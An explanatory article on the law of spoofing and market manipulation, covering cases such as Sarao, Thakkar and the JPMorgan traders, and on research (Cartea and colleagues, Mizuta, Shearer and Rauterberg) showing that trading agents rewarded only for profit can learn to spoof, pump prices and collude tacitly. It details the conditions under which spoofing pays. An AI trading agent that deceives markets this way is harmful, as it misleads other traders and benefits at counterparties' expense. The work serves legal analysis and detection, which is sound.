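The builder of a learning agent also gives instructions, but they concern the reward, the training data and the available actions. An instruction to "maximize profit, minus a penalty for risk" is not evidence of a plan to spoof. Sarao had to ask for software that would stop people from trading against his large orders, and this was his most incriminating request. An agent that loses reward for holding too many contracts has a reason to avoid those trades without anyone asking. Instructions would still prove intent if, for example, somebody had rewarded the agent for moving the price.

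### The programmer who went on trial

Sarao worked with several programmers, and prosecutors charged one of them, Jitesh Thakkar. Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a Chicago software firm, and had served on a CFTC advisory subcommittee on automated and high-frequency trading. In the criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Jitesh Thakkar* (LaBerta, 2018), an FBI agent describes the "back of book" function that Edge built for Sarao. Whenever another trader placed an order behind Sarao's at the same price, the function could add one contract to his order, which sent it to the back of the queue. Sarao could then show a large order at the best price with little risk that it would trade.

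Thakkar had discussed the function with Sarao by email, asked when the software should delete a partly filled order, and sent him a contract with the remark that "he doesn't want to be hit". The prosecution argued that this showed Thakkar had helped Sarao to spoof, while the defence argued that it showed only that a customer wanted his orders at the back of the order book. Thakkar had never met Sarao in person, and his firm received about $24,000 for the work and no share of the profits, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

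Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy halfway through the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury could not agree on the two spoofing counts, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal, and the government dropped the case. The main question had been whether Thakkar knew what Sarao would do with the software.

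The CFTC's civil case ended in a settlement. In 2020 Edge consented to an order finding that it had aided and abetted Sarao's spoofing. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) reports that, according to the order, Edge knew about his plan when it programmed the function. Edge paid $72,600, and the CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar himself (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). Because the parties settled, no court had to decide whether the evidence that failed to convince ten jurors would have met the lower civil standard of proof.

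The CFTC has continued to use aiding and abetting charges against people who build systems. Mondaq's *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit* describes a settlement that held an engineering executive liable on this theory, although the case concerned another kind of fraud. But the theory applies only if there is someone to aid. Prosecutors could point to Sarao's plan and argue about how much Thakkar knew of it. If a learning agent discovers the pattern by itself, there might be no human plan for its programmer to know about.

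### What code can show

Coscia described his strategy to Park in if-then rules. One rule, which Starkweather and Nelken (2019) quote from the trial transcript in *Artificial Intent*, was to bid for ten contracts if the gap between the best bid and the best offer was two price steps. A program made of such rules always does the same thing in the same market conditions, so an expert can trace a cancellation to the rule that caused it. A prosecutor could tell Coscia's jury that the software was "designed to cancel" because a person had chosen each of the three conditions for cancelling.

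Code is weaker evidence of intent when its author and its user are different people. The back-of-book function did what Sarao wanted, but ten jurors were not convinced that Thakkar shared his purpose. Code shows what a program does, but prosecutors usually need other evidence to prove why someone wrote or used it. Coscia's cancellation rules were unusually strong evidence of purpose because together they left almost no circumstances in which a large order was supposed to trade.

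Starkweather and Nelken, two financial litigation consultants, predicted that courts would learn less from code as trading firms adopted machine learning. Even the developers of a neural network may be unable to explain its output, and two copies of the same design can behave differently if trained on different data. The consultants also asked who would be responsible if a trading model started to spoof without its designers intending it, but did not offer an answer.

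For a learned strategy, investigators would still have the training code, which specifies the reward function and the possible actions, and perhaps versions of the policy saved at different stages of training. They could also run the finished policy in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human trader. These tests might identify what triggers a cancellation more reliably than Coscia's explanations did. But they would only produce more data about behaviour, whereas Coscia's code was so damaging because it revealed a rule that somebody had chosen.

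### Messages and witnesses

Employees' messages can reveal a program's purpose even when all its trades are real. In 2014 the SEC issued an order against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm that filled other traders' leftover orders at Nasdaq's closing price. A program code-named "Gravy" bought or sold the same shares in the last two seconds of the day, which pushed the closing price in Athena's favour. A firm that is about to sell shares at the close has an honest reason to buy them first, so the direction of the trades was weak evidence of intent. But in internal emails, employees discussed how their trading affected prices and called this "owning the game". Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

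Smith and Nowak, the JPMorgan traders, entered their orders by hand, so there was no program to examine or programmer to question. Both worked on the bank's precious-metals desk, which Nowak ran. Three former colleagues who had admitted to spoofing testified against them. One said that the two had taught him to spoof, and that Smith had explained it by saying "size moves the market". Another had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen when somebody traded against one of his spoof orders. Before an interview with the bank's compliance staff, Nowak reminded this second colleague that "every order we placed, we intended to trade".

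In August 2022 the jury convicted both men of fraud, attempted price manipulation and spoofing. It acquitted them of racketeering, a charge that *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme* (Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes as rare in such cases. The CFTC's separate lawsuit ended in December 2025 with consent judgments that require Smith to pay $200,000, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

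False explanations can also be evidence of intent. When the German exchange Eurex asked about Sarao's cancellations in 2010, he replied that he entered and deleted every order by hand and used no program to reduce the chance of a fill. Christopher Jordan, a third JPMorgan trader, testified to the CFTC in 2010 that he had never placed an order he did not intend to execute, but in 2018 he told the FBI that he had placed orders intending to cancel them, "to mislead the market". He also said he had not thought it was wrong. The jury convicted him of wire fraud after the judge explained that a conviction did not require him to have known that his conduct was illegal.

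The appeals court upheld all three convictions. Judge Thomas Kirsch, quoting one of the court's earlier decisions, said the deception lay in the difference between "the public perception of the intent to trade and the private intent to cancel". Witnesses from the exchange had testified in that earlier case that its rules required traders to place orders with the intent to buy or sell, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Pacilio*. An order therefore carries an implied promise, which a spoofer makes in bad faith.

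*Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, objects that a spoof order is hardly a false statement if the trader must honour it whenever somebody accepts it. This resembles Coscia's argument that his orders were real, and it has the same weakness. The promise that matters to other traders is that the order reflects a wish to trade, and a trader can break that promise while honouring the occasional accidental fill.

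A learning agent poses a different problem for the court's theory, because other traders would still assume that somebody wanted to trade, but perhaps nobody would have privately intended to cancel. Messages could still show what people knew. If an engineer noticed the pattern and sent an email recommending that the agent be left on, the email would show knowledge from that day onwards, but not that anybody intended the earlier orders. An email that only expressed concern about the pattern might prove only recklessness, which is not enough under the spoofing ban. Colleagues could testify about the people around the agent, but the agent itself would show no frustration for them to describe when one of its orders filled.

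### Trading statistics

At the JPMorgan trial, the finance expert Kumar Venkataraman compared large spoof orders with genuine orders in 100 trading episodes. Smith traded 0.18 percent of the contracts in his spoof orders and 79.11 percent of those in his genuine orders. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22 and 90.11 percent. Venkataraman testified that this pattern made no economic sense if the two men had wanted the spoof orders to trade.

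Smith and Nowak hardly disputed that their trading looked like spoofing. They argued that it was also consistent with innocent behaviour and that the government could not prove intent. The jurors heard far more than statistics, including testimony from three men who said they had spoofed in the same way. After a week of deliberation, the jury still reported that it was deadlocked, and it reached a verdict only after the judge told it to keep trying.

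Prosecutors and regulators often have less evidence. Leonard and colleagues suggest that manipulators have become more careful about what they write, and that a spoofer who works alone has little reason to write anything. Investigators then look at how often the trader had orders on both sides of the book, how soon a cancellation followed a fill on the other side, and how far the cancelled orders were from the best price. They also check whether another strategy could explain the pattern, because a market maker who constantly trades on both sides will sometimes produce spoofing-like sequences by accident.

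The CFTC relied heavily on patterns of this kind when it sued Igor Oystacher, a futures trader in Chicago, and his firm 3Red Trading in 2015. It alleged that he placed large orders at or near the best price, waited for others to join them, then cancelled and immediately traded in the opposite direction. Oystacher traded by hand and maintained that his orders were genuine. A trader who changes his mind could produce one such reversal, so the CFTC's case depended on repetition. The parties settled in 2016 for $2.5 million, so no court decided at trial whether the pattern was enough to prove intent.

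The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) went further in its 2022 decision against the bond-futures trader Diego Urra. It apparently had no messages that contradicted his explanation, so it inferred manipulation from features of his large orders, including their size, low fill rate, distance from the best price and timing. The FCA did not accept that he had been hedging, partly because hedging would have produced more varied order sizes, whereas his were often identical.

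The FCA counted 129 occasions of abuse in two months but discussed a sample of only ten. Leonard and colleagues point out that it did not explain how it chose the ten or whether they were representative. If an investigator searches thousands of orders for sequences that look like spoofing and presents the ten best, the sample will look convincing whatever the trader intended. Because Urra challenged the decision, the FCA had to prove its case from the beginning. British law defines manipulation by its effect, as in the earlier case against the trading firm Da Vinci Invest. Even a win for the FCA would therefore not show that statistics can satisfy the American requirement of intent.

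American courts have been cautious about inferring intent from cancellations alone. In *CP Stone Fort Holdings v. Doe(s)* (2016), a federal judge in Chicago rejected the argument that a trader who cancelled orders must never have meant to trade on them. Ripple distinguished that case from Coscia's partly because Coscia had commissioned a program to create the illusion of market movement. He also wrote that in cases built on circumstantial evidence, "no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing".

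American law allows prosecutors to prove intent by circumstantial evidence, so a jury can convict on statistics alone. But the juries that convicted Coscia and the JPMorgan traders also heard from people who could explain what the orders were for, so those convictions don't show whether statistics would have been enough. Sarao pleaded guilty and Oystacher settled, so neither case reached a jury verdict.

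Of the four kinds of evidence, only the statistics would be unchanged if an agent had learned the strategy. The fill rate would still be 0.18 percent, and the gap between small and large orders would be just as striking. But inferring intent from those numbers relies on an assumption about people. Someone who repeats a profitable trick thousands of times almost certainly knows how it works, so a jury can treat the repetition as evidence of a plan. An agent's repetition could instead result from training, which leads it to repeat whatever earned high rewards. The statistics could still show that its large orders served as decoys, but not that anyone intended them to.

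## How an agent told only to make money can learn to spoof

Cartea and colleagues asked whether spoofing can be the most profitable policy for an ordinary market maker when nobody has told its trading agent to deceive anyone. They calculated which policy earns the highest total reward in a simplified order book, instead of training one particular program and observing it. They did so because any learning method that reliably finds the best policy will end up with that one. Their first draft dates from November 2023. The latest version is in co-author García Arenas's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*. This version tightens the main theorem and tries several variations.

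### What the agent observes, does and earns

The agent acts at regular intervals, for example every five seconds. The state combines its inventory of shares with one of the three types of book. Inventory is negative if the agent has sold shares it didn't have and must buy them back. If inventory can range from −5 to 5, there are only 33 possible states. In most of them the agent can choose from seven actions:

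| Action | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Small buy | A limit order to buy one share at the best bid |
| Small sell | A limit order to sell one share at the best ask |
| Large buy | A limit order at the best bid, big enough to make the book buy-heavy |
| Large sell | A limit order at the best ask, big enough to make the book sell-heavy |
| Market buy | A market order to buy one share |
| Market sell | A market order to sell one share |
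| Nothing | No order |

Limit orders that have not filled by the end of the interval lapse. The reward for each interval is:

reward = change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

Wealth is the agent's cash plus the value of its shares at the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If the best bid is $50.00 and the best ask is $50.01, an agent whose limit order to buy fills at the bid pays $50.00 for a share valued at $50.005, so it gains half a cent. It also gains half a cent per share when a limit order to sell fills at the ask, and loses half a cent per share when it buys or sells with a market order.

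The number α sets the size of the agent's penalty for holding inventory. The penalty per interval is α for one share, 4α for two and 9α for three. The price is as likely to rise as to fall, so the agent has nothing to gain from merely holding shares, and its ideal inventory is zero. The reward includes neither the imbalance nor the other traders.

The imbalance matters because a large order changes it. Cartea and colleagues assume that after a large buy order the book will be buy-heavy in the next interval, even though the order has lapsed by then. They reason that other traders see the order and add their own buy orders after a short delay, so the imbalance outlasts the large order. They also assume that at most one share of a large order fills, because few sell market orders arrive while the book is buy-heavy.

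Under these assumptions, a large buy order and a small one earn the same reward in the interval when the agent posts them, because they have the same chance of a fill, the same gain and the same penalty. They differ only in the resulting order book. An agent that ignored future rewards would have no reason to choose the large order.

Cartea and colleagues define spoofing as a sequence because no single action is enough to count. The sequence is a large buy order in one interval followed by a sell limit order in the next, or a large sell order followed by a buy limit order. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) narrows this definition to cases where the large order goes against what the agent needs, such as a large buy order from an agent that already holds too many shares.

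In the model, the size of a large order has no use except to tilt the order book, so the sequence can be called manipulative without establishing what the agent intended. An investigator can't infer manipulation from the size of a real order, because traders also post large orders when they have a lot to buy.

### Two conditions on fill probabilities

Whether the sequence pays depends on how much easier it is to sell in a buy-heavy book, and to buy in a sell-heavy one. Cartea and colleagues measured this with Nasdaq data from April 2023. They added imaginary small orders to the back of the real queues and checked whether the trading that followed would have reached them. For Cisco shares, the chances of a fill within five seconds were:

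| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order at the best ask | 0.0674 | 0.1005 | 0.1768 |
| Buy order at the best bid | 0.1851 | 0.1034 | 0.0713 |

Their theorem presupposes the pattern in this table, where sell orders fill more easily, and buy orders less easily, as the book moves from sell-heavy to buy-heavy. It then sets two conditions:

1. In a buy-heavy book, a sell order is more likely to fill than a buy order. For Cisco, 0.1768 is greater than 0.0713.
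2. In a sell-heavy book, a buy order is more likely to fill than a sell order. For Cisco, 0.1851 is greater than 0.0674.

For an agent with shares to sell, the first condition means that once a large buy order has made the book buy-heavy, the agent does better by selling than by continuing to buy, which completes the sequence. The second condition gives the agent a reason to start the sequence. In a sell-heavy book, its sell order would probably sit unfilled, so for some values of α the agent does better by posting a large buy order first. For an agent that has to buy shares back, the two conditions swap roles.

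If both conditions hold, the best policy includes spoofing for a range of α. The agent spoofs when it holds shares and the book is sell-heavy, and when it owes shares and the book is buy-heavy. In a neutral book, the theorem guarantees spoofing for only one of these two positions. The conditions are easy to meet because they require little more than that traders buy when the book leans towards buying and sell when it leans towards selling. Most order books where traders treat the imbalance as a signal would probably meet them.

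García Arenas's version of the theorem also requires that a large order make the intended tilt more likely, and that the two highest fill probabilities (0.1768 and 0.1851 for Cisco) be close to each other.

### The gain from tilting the book

Suppose the Cisco book is neutral and the agent has two intervals in which to post one buy order and then one sell order. The expected number of fills is the sum of the two probabilities:

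| Sequence | Buy order | Sell order | Expected fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small buy, then sell | 0.1034 | 0.1005 | 0.2039 |
| Large buy, then sell | 0.1034 | 0.1768 | 0.2802 |

The buy order has the same chance of being filled in both rows, so the gain of 0.0763 fills comes only from tilting the book. The chance of a sale in the first row is slightly too low because it assumes that the book stays neutral after a small order. In the Cisco data, the book stayed neutral only 70 percent of the time and otherwise became buy-heavy or sell-heavy about equally often. Averaging over the three possibilities raises the chance of a sale to 0.1070 and lowers the gain to 0.0698.

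Each fill earns half a cent, so the gain is about 0.035 cents per attempt. A Q-learning agent would find this gain without any information about what other traders believe. At some point in training it posts a large buy order at random, which puts it in the buy-heavy state, where selling has a higher value in its table. With a γ of 0.95, the update passes 95 percent of that advantage back to the large buy order. Counting only the next sale, the value of "large buy" settles about 0.033 cents above the value of "small buy".

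The reverse sequence, a large sell order and then a buy order, gives slightly more expected fills (0.1005 + 0.1851 = 0.2856). So the theorem guarantees spoofing from a neutral Cisco book at five seconds only for an agent that has to buy shares back. An agent with shares to sell is certain to spoof, at some value of α, only when the book is sell-heavy.

### How the inventory penalty decides

An agent that already holds too many shares takes a risk by posting a large buy order, because the order may fill. Suppose the agent holds two Cisco shares and the order book is sell-heavy. It could post a small sell order in each of the next two intervals, or post a large buy order in the first and a sell order in the second.

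The two sell orders have chances of filling of 0.0674 and about 0.0902, the second averaged over the likely states of the book five seconds later. For the spoofing sequence, the chances are 0.1851 and 0.1768. It produces an average of 0.204 more fills, worth about 0.102 cents. Only two-fifths of this advantage comes from the tilt, and the rest comes from how easily buy orders of any size fill in a sell-heavy book.

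The spoofing sequence also leaves the agent with more shares on average. If the large buy order fills, the agent holds three shares and its penalty jumps from 4α to 9α, whereas a sale would have reduced it to α. Over the two intervals, the expected penalty is higher by about 1.92α. Whether spoofing is worthwhile depends on the size of α:

| α | Extra gain from fills | Extra inventory penalty | Net advantage of spoofing |
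|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 cents | 0.102 cents | 0.002 cents | 0.100 cents |
| 0.01 cents | 0.102 cents | 0.019 cents | 0.083 cents |
| 0.1 cents | 0.102 cents | 0.192 cents | −0.090 cents |

The break-even value is about 0.053 cents. The true cutoff will differ because this calculation covers only two intervals, while the agent's policy also depends on how long it may be stuck with a third share.

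Cartea and colleagues solved the full problem and found that the best action changes in a fixed order as α rises. For an agent with shares to sell, the order is small buy, large buy, large sell, small sell and finally market sell, although some of these may never be best. A very cautious agent pays half the spread to sell a share immediately, while a less cautious one can risk posting a buy order even though it has shares to sell.

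Less risk-averse agents also spoof in more situations. Buying one more share raises an agent's penalty by 3α per interval if it already holds one share, but by 11α if it holds five. An agent with a moderate α might therefore spoof only when its inventory is close to zero, while one with a low α would also spoof when its inventory is larger.

The agent also never spoofs if α is above a certain value, and Cartea and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit on that value. With the Cisco figures for five seconds, the limit is roughly 30 cents, about thirty times the spread, which is too high for a firm to use as a safety setting. By their rule of thumb, α has to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the agent will not make markets at all.

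Narrowing the spread has a more useful effect, because each fill then earns less while the inventory penalty stays the same. In the example above, halving the spread would halve the break-even value of α to about 0.027 cents. As the spread approaches zero, spoofing disappears from the best policy, because the agent can use market orders at almost no cost and no longer has to wait for a fill. Cisco's spread was already close to its minimum of one price step, so it could hardly narrow further unless the exchange allowed smaller steps.

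### The Nasdaq tests

Cartea and colleagues checked six stocks (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. Both conditions held in all 18 cases. Tesla at one second violates the pattern the theorem assumes, but only by a difference of 0.0001 between two fill probabilities. The later theorem also requires the two highest probabilities to be close. Microsoft at half a second doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case, but the agent might still spoof.

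This test is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't show the large differences between stocks in how much there is to gain. At five seconds, a buy-heavy book raises the chance of selling a Cisco share by 76 percent compared with a neutral book. For Microsoft the increase is only 8 percent, because orders there fill quickly anyway.

The tests also assume that a large order always tilts the book. García Arenas calculated how often it could fail to do so before the theorem stopped applying. For most of the stocks, the limit was between 20 and 50 percent of the time. The limits for Cisco and Intel were much lower, and at five seconds a large Cisco order could fail at most 16 percent of the time.

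Neither version of the work measures how often large orders succeed, but the average queues suggest how large they would have to be. A book is buy-heavy when the bid has more than twice as many shares as the ask. Cisco had about 2,090 shares at the best bid and 2,050 at the best ask, so an order for about 2,000 shares would be enough to tilt an average book. In Microsoft, where the queues averaged fewer than 120 shares, about 125 would be enough. Tilting the book brings a lot in Cisco and little in Microsoft, but it takes a much larger order in Cisco.

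In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) provide some evidence that large orders can have this kind of effect. They trained a neural network on data from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price movements from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. They estimate that 31 percent of large orders could have spoofed the market. An honest order of the same size in the same place would get the same score, so the estimate doesn't measure how many orders came from spoofers.

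### When a fill is good for the agent

Spoofers normally don't want their large orders to fill, but the agent sometimes earns more when its large order does. In the sell-heavy Cisco example, a fill gives the agent a third share at half a cent below the midpoint, just as the book becomes buy-heavy and shares become easier to sell. Holding three shares instead of two costs the agent an extra 5α per interval. If α is 0.01 cents, that is 0.05 cents per interval, so the fill pays off if the agent can sell the extra share within about ten intervals. If α is 0.05 cents, the agent has only two intervals to sell it.

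Cartea and colleagues compared the agent's expected future reward when its large order filled and when it did not. At five-second intervals, the agent trading Amazon shares spoofed only at values of α where it gained more from a fill. The Cisco agent did the same at low values of α, but it also spoofed at some higher values where a fill would have lowered its expected reward.

The Amazon result does not hold at half-second intervals. When García Arenas repeated the comparison at that speed, both stocks had some values of α where the agent gained from a fill and others where it lost. This may be because the agent was less likely to sell an extra share in the shorter interval. In a buy-heavy book, an Amazon sell order had a 57 percent chance of filling within five seconds, but only a 9 percent chance within half a second.

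García Arenas therefore uses "spoofing" only when the agent gains more if the large order does not fill, and calls the other case "manipulation for a round-trip trade", meaning a purchase and a quick resale. Other traders see the same misleading order in both cases, but the American ban fits the second poorly because it depends on intent to cancel before execution.

### Two agents in one market

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two learning agents trading in the same order book, one with an α of 0.01 cents and the other with an α of 0.001 cents. Each agent's state included the imbalance and its own inventory, but not the other agent's. If both posted large orders on the same side, the imbalance shifted toward that side. If they posted them on opposite sides, the effects cancelled out.

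Each agent started with the policy that would have been best if it had been alone, and then continued to learn by Q-learning in the other's presence until neither policy had changed for 100,000 intervals. The researchers repeated this training 1,000 times. They then counted how many spoofing sequences each agent completed, on average, in 50 intervals of one second:

| Starting inventory | Amazon, first agent | Amazon, second agent | Cisco, first agent | Cisco, second agent |
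|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have none | 22.5 | 29.2 | 20.1 | 36.5 |
| Both hold four shares | 12.7 | 19.3 | 0 | 13.0 |
| First holds four, second owes four | 12.0 | 18.2 | 0 | 10.8 |

The less risk-averse second agent spoofed more in every row. Before the agents trained together, the difference was smaller, and in some of the Cisco simulations the first agent spoofed more. The counts can reach 36 in 50 intervals because a large sell order can complete one sequence and start the next.

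The agents learned to coordinate, although they had no way to communicate. When both started without shares, each took advantage of the tilts the other created. When they started with shares to sell or buy back, the first agent left more of the tilting to the second and traded on the result. In the last two Cisco rows, the first agent completed no spoofing sequences, so an investigator who looked only at its orders would have found no spoofing, even though it benefited from the second agent's.

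In all the Amazon and Cisco simulations, fewer than 5 percent of large orders met another large order on the opposite side. This kind of coordination requires no agreement, and researchers have found something similar in pricing programs that learn to collude. The result is less general than the one for a single agent. Q-learning loses its guarantee of finding the best policy when another learner keeps changing the market, so no theorem establishes that other pairs of agents would settle into the same pattern.

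### What the model leaves out

Under the model's rules, all the agent's limit orders, genuine and misleading, expire at the end of the interval, so the agent never decides to cancel one. Coscia's software cancelled its large orders as soon as one of them filled. A real agent that could cancel orders might learn to do the same, which would make spoofing safer than it is in the model. García Arenas also points out that nobody cancels an order that expires on a timer, so the American definition of spoofing might not cover it.

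By contrast, the assumption that only one share of a large order can fill makes spoofing look safer than it is. A single seller could trade against several hundred shares of a 2,000-share order, and since the penalty rises with the square of inventory, one such fill could wipe out the gains from many successful attempts. García Arenas tried a version in which two shares could fill, and the agent still spoofed, but this did not test fills of several hundred shares.

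Other traders' responses are also fixed. The fill probabilities come from a market where genuine orders presumably caused much of the imbalance, and Cartea and colleagues assume that a misleading order would have the same effect. If agents spoofed all the time, other traders might stop trusting the book, and the probabilities would move closer together. García Arenas acknowledges this possibility and suggests rechecking the conditions with new data. The signal might still survive, as it usually did in Wang and Wellman's simulations.

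The model also ignores the effect of the imbalance on the price. García Arenas argues that including this effect would make manipulation more common, because a large buy order might raise the price shortly before the agent sells. The agent still spoofed when the model was changed so that trading stopped after 30 intervals, when the price tended to rise, and when the agent could post orders at three different prices on each side.

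The most important assumption for a real firm is that the agent finds the best policy. For a single agent, Cartea and colleagues used policy iteration to calculate that policy directly from the known probabilities. A real agent has to estimate everything from experience. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, according to which trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, with volume imbalance among the most important. With that many inputs, the agent needs a neural network instead of a table, and training one doesn't guarantee the best policy.

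The gain is also small compared with the noise. In the model, an agent that holds one share gains or loses one price step in every interval, and for Cisco that step is one cent. The agent would need thousands of trials to detect an average advantage of 0.033 cents among such swings. A fast simulator can run them cheaply, but in a live market they would take days and cost money. The theorem therefore shows that a profit-maximizing agent has an incentive to spoof, but not that it will learn to do so in a given training run. Byrd's simulated agent, which learned to spoof through trial and error, is more direct evidence that training can produce spoofing.

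## Other experiments with agents that learned to manipulate prices

Cartea and colleagues did not explicitly include manipulation in their agent's reward function or list of actions. In many other experiments on "learning to manipulate", the researchers listed manipulation among the agent's actions or rewarded its result. The difference matters for proving intent, since a person chose those actions and rewards.

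As Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) explain in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2015) gave their agent a predefined set of honest and manipulative moves. These included spoofing and "pinging", which means sending small orders to find out whether large hidden ones are waiting. The agent only had to learn when each move was profitable, given the trading costs, the penalties and the number of other orders in the market. An experiment like this can show what makes spoofing attractive, but not whether an agent would invent it.

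### A position tied to a benchmark

A benchmark is a published price or rate that other contracts use to calculate payments. Regulators and scholars began to look closely at benchmarks after the 2011 scandal over LIBOR, an interest rate that banks had manipulated. Some benchmarks come from actual trades, such as the volume-weighted average price:

VWAP = Σ(price × quantity) / Σ(quantity)

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) used a simulated market to study how a trader could distort a financial benchmark. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added a manipulator that learned its strategy with a neural network. Only the manipulator holds contracts whose value depends on the benchmark. The other traders follow "zero-intelligence" strategies, which are simple, partly random rules that don't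 account for what the manipulator might be doing.

The manipulator's gain is its profit from trading plus whatever its contracts earn from the benchmark. An invented example shows why the second part changes what it learns. Other traders exchange 1,000 shares at $20.00, which is what the shares are worth. The manipulator then buys 100 shares at $20.40 and so overpays by $40. The VWAP rises by about 3.6 cents, and the result depends on how many shares its contracts cover:

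| Shares covered by the contracts | Loss on the purchase | Gain on the contracts | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $0 | −$40 |
| 1,100 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| 5,000 | $40 | $182 | $142 |

The break-even position of 1,100 shares equals the total volume traded, and it stays the same however much the manipulator overpays. It would be smaller if the purchase also raised the price other people paid.

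An agent rewarded only for its trading profit would be in the first row, and training would teach it not to overpay. The manipulator learns to trade at a loss only because its reward includes the outside position. In Shearer and Rauterberg's simulations, the manipulator earned less from trading when it manipulated, but its gain on the benchmark was larger than this loss. The traders as a group also earned less from trading. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that whoever holds the other side of the benchmark contracts also loses. Those people may not trade in the market, so an investigator who looked only at the order book would miss some of the harm.

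The agent's builders rewarded it for a favourable benchmark, though nobody instructed it to move the benchmark. In a real firm, that choice of reward would be useful but inconclusive evidence of intent. A firm might include all its holdings in the reward because it wants the agent to manage total profit and risk. The reward function would then prove that somebody knew the agent could profit from the benchmark, but not that anybody wanted the benchmark distorted.

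### Buying so that others will buy

Two years earlier, *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) left manipulation out of both the reward and the actions. It used a genetic algorithm, which tests many trading plans, keeps the most profitable ones, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. The search took 15 million runs of an artificial market that included trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising.

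The plan that emerged involved buying heavily at one point, which raised the price. The trend followers then helped push the price further above the shares' fundamental value. This is a pump-and-dump, in which a trader drives up a price and sells to the people who follow.

Mizuta then changed only whether the agent's trades affected the price. They no longer did, as in a backtest, where a firm replays historical prices to see what a strategy would have earned. The agent now tended to buy when shares were cheap compared with their fundamental value, and it did not discover manipulation. An agent's purchases can't raise the price in a replay, so it has no chance to learn manipulation from their effects.

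A firm that trains an agent only on replayed prices is therefore less likely to end up with a manipulator. But the choice of simulator is weak evidence of anyone's purpose, because firms have a good reason to prefer one that responds to the agent's orders. An agent that has never seen its orders move the price may trade far too aggressively in a real market.

Mizuta's comparison also resembles the but-for test from *Phillips*, which is whether a trade would have happened without the intent to deceive. An investigator could train the same agent twice, once in a market where its trades move the price and once in a market where they don't, and see which trades it makes only in the first. This would show which trades depended on moving the price, but not that anybody intended to move it.

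In July 2026, Tsaknaki and colleagues studied the pump-and-dump again, using a neural network that chose how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps and had to finish with no shares. Their market has no trend followers. Manipulation is possible because a large order moves the price only slightly more than a small one. The lasting price change is proportional to the order size raised to the power of 0.1, so 20 orders to buy one share each raise the price by 20 units, while a single order to sell all 20 lowers it by only about 1.35 units. The agent can therefore buy in small orders and sell everything at once, although a large sale also has a temporary cost.

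After 500 practice episodes, the agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything at the last one. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested it in 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility, and compared it with a strategy computed from full knowledge of the market. The average gains are in ten-thousandths of a price unit:

| Volatility | Trained agent | Distinguishable from zero? | Full-knowledge strategy | Distinguishable from zero? |
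|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | No | 48 | No |
| 0.0030 | 5 | Yes | 25 | No |
| 0.0020 | 5 | Yes | 23 | Yes |

The highest level is the one estimated from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that level, random price movements drowned out the gain even for a trader who knew exactly how the market worked. At the middle level, the agent made a small profit, while a conventional method that first estimated the market's behaviour from 500 sample trades lost money.

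The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent discovered manipulation than it looks. The reward at each step is the price times the number of shares bought, minus a trading cost, so the formula directly rewards buying. The agent must end with no shares, so it then has to sell. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign in the formula, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, and they attribute the direction of trading to the reward. The agent may have bought for 20 steps because the formula rewarded buying, not because it had learned that a rising price would be profitable.

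### Restraint without an agreement

Several learning agents in one market can also affect prices by trading less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few speculators receive private information about an asset's value. When they trade on it, they push the price towards that value, which reduces the profit left for all of them, so they would all earn more if they all traded less.

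The incentives are easiest to see with two traders. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a simplified market in which "intensity" is the size of a trader's order relative to the value of its information. Their formulas give these average profits:

| Intensity of first trader | Intensity of second trader | Profit of first | Profit of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
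| 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, where neither trader can gain by changing only its own orders. In the second row, the two act as a cartel and earn an eighth more. In the third row, the first trader cheats and gains at the other's expense, so a cartel lasts only if cheating has consequences.

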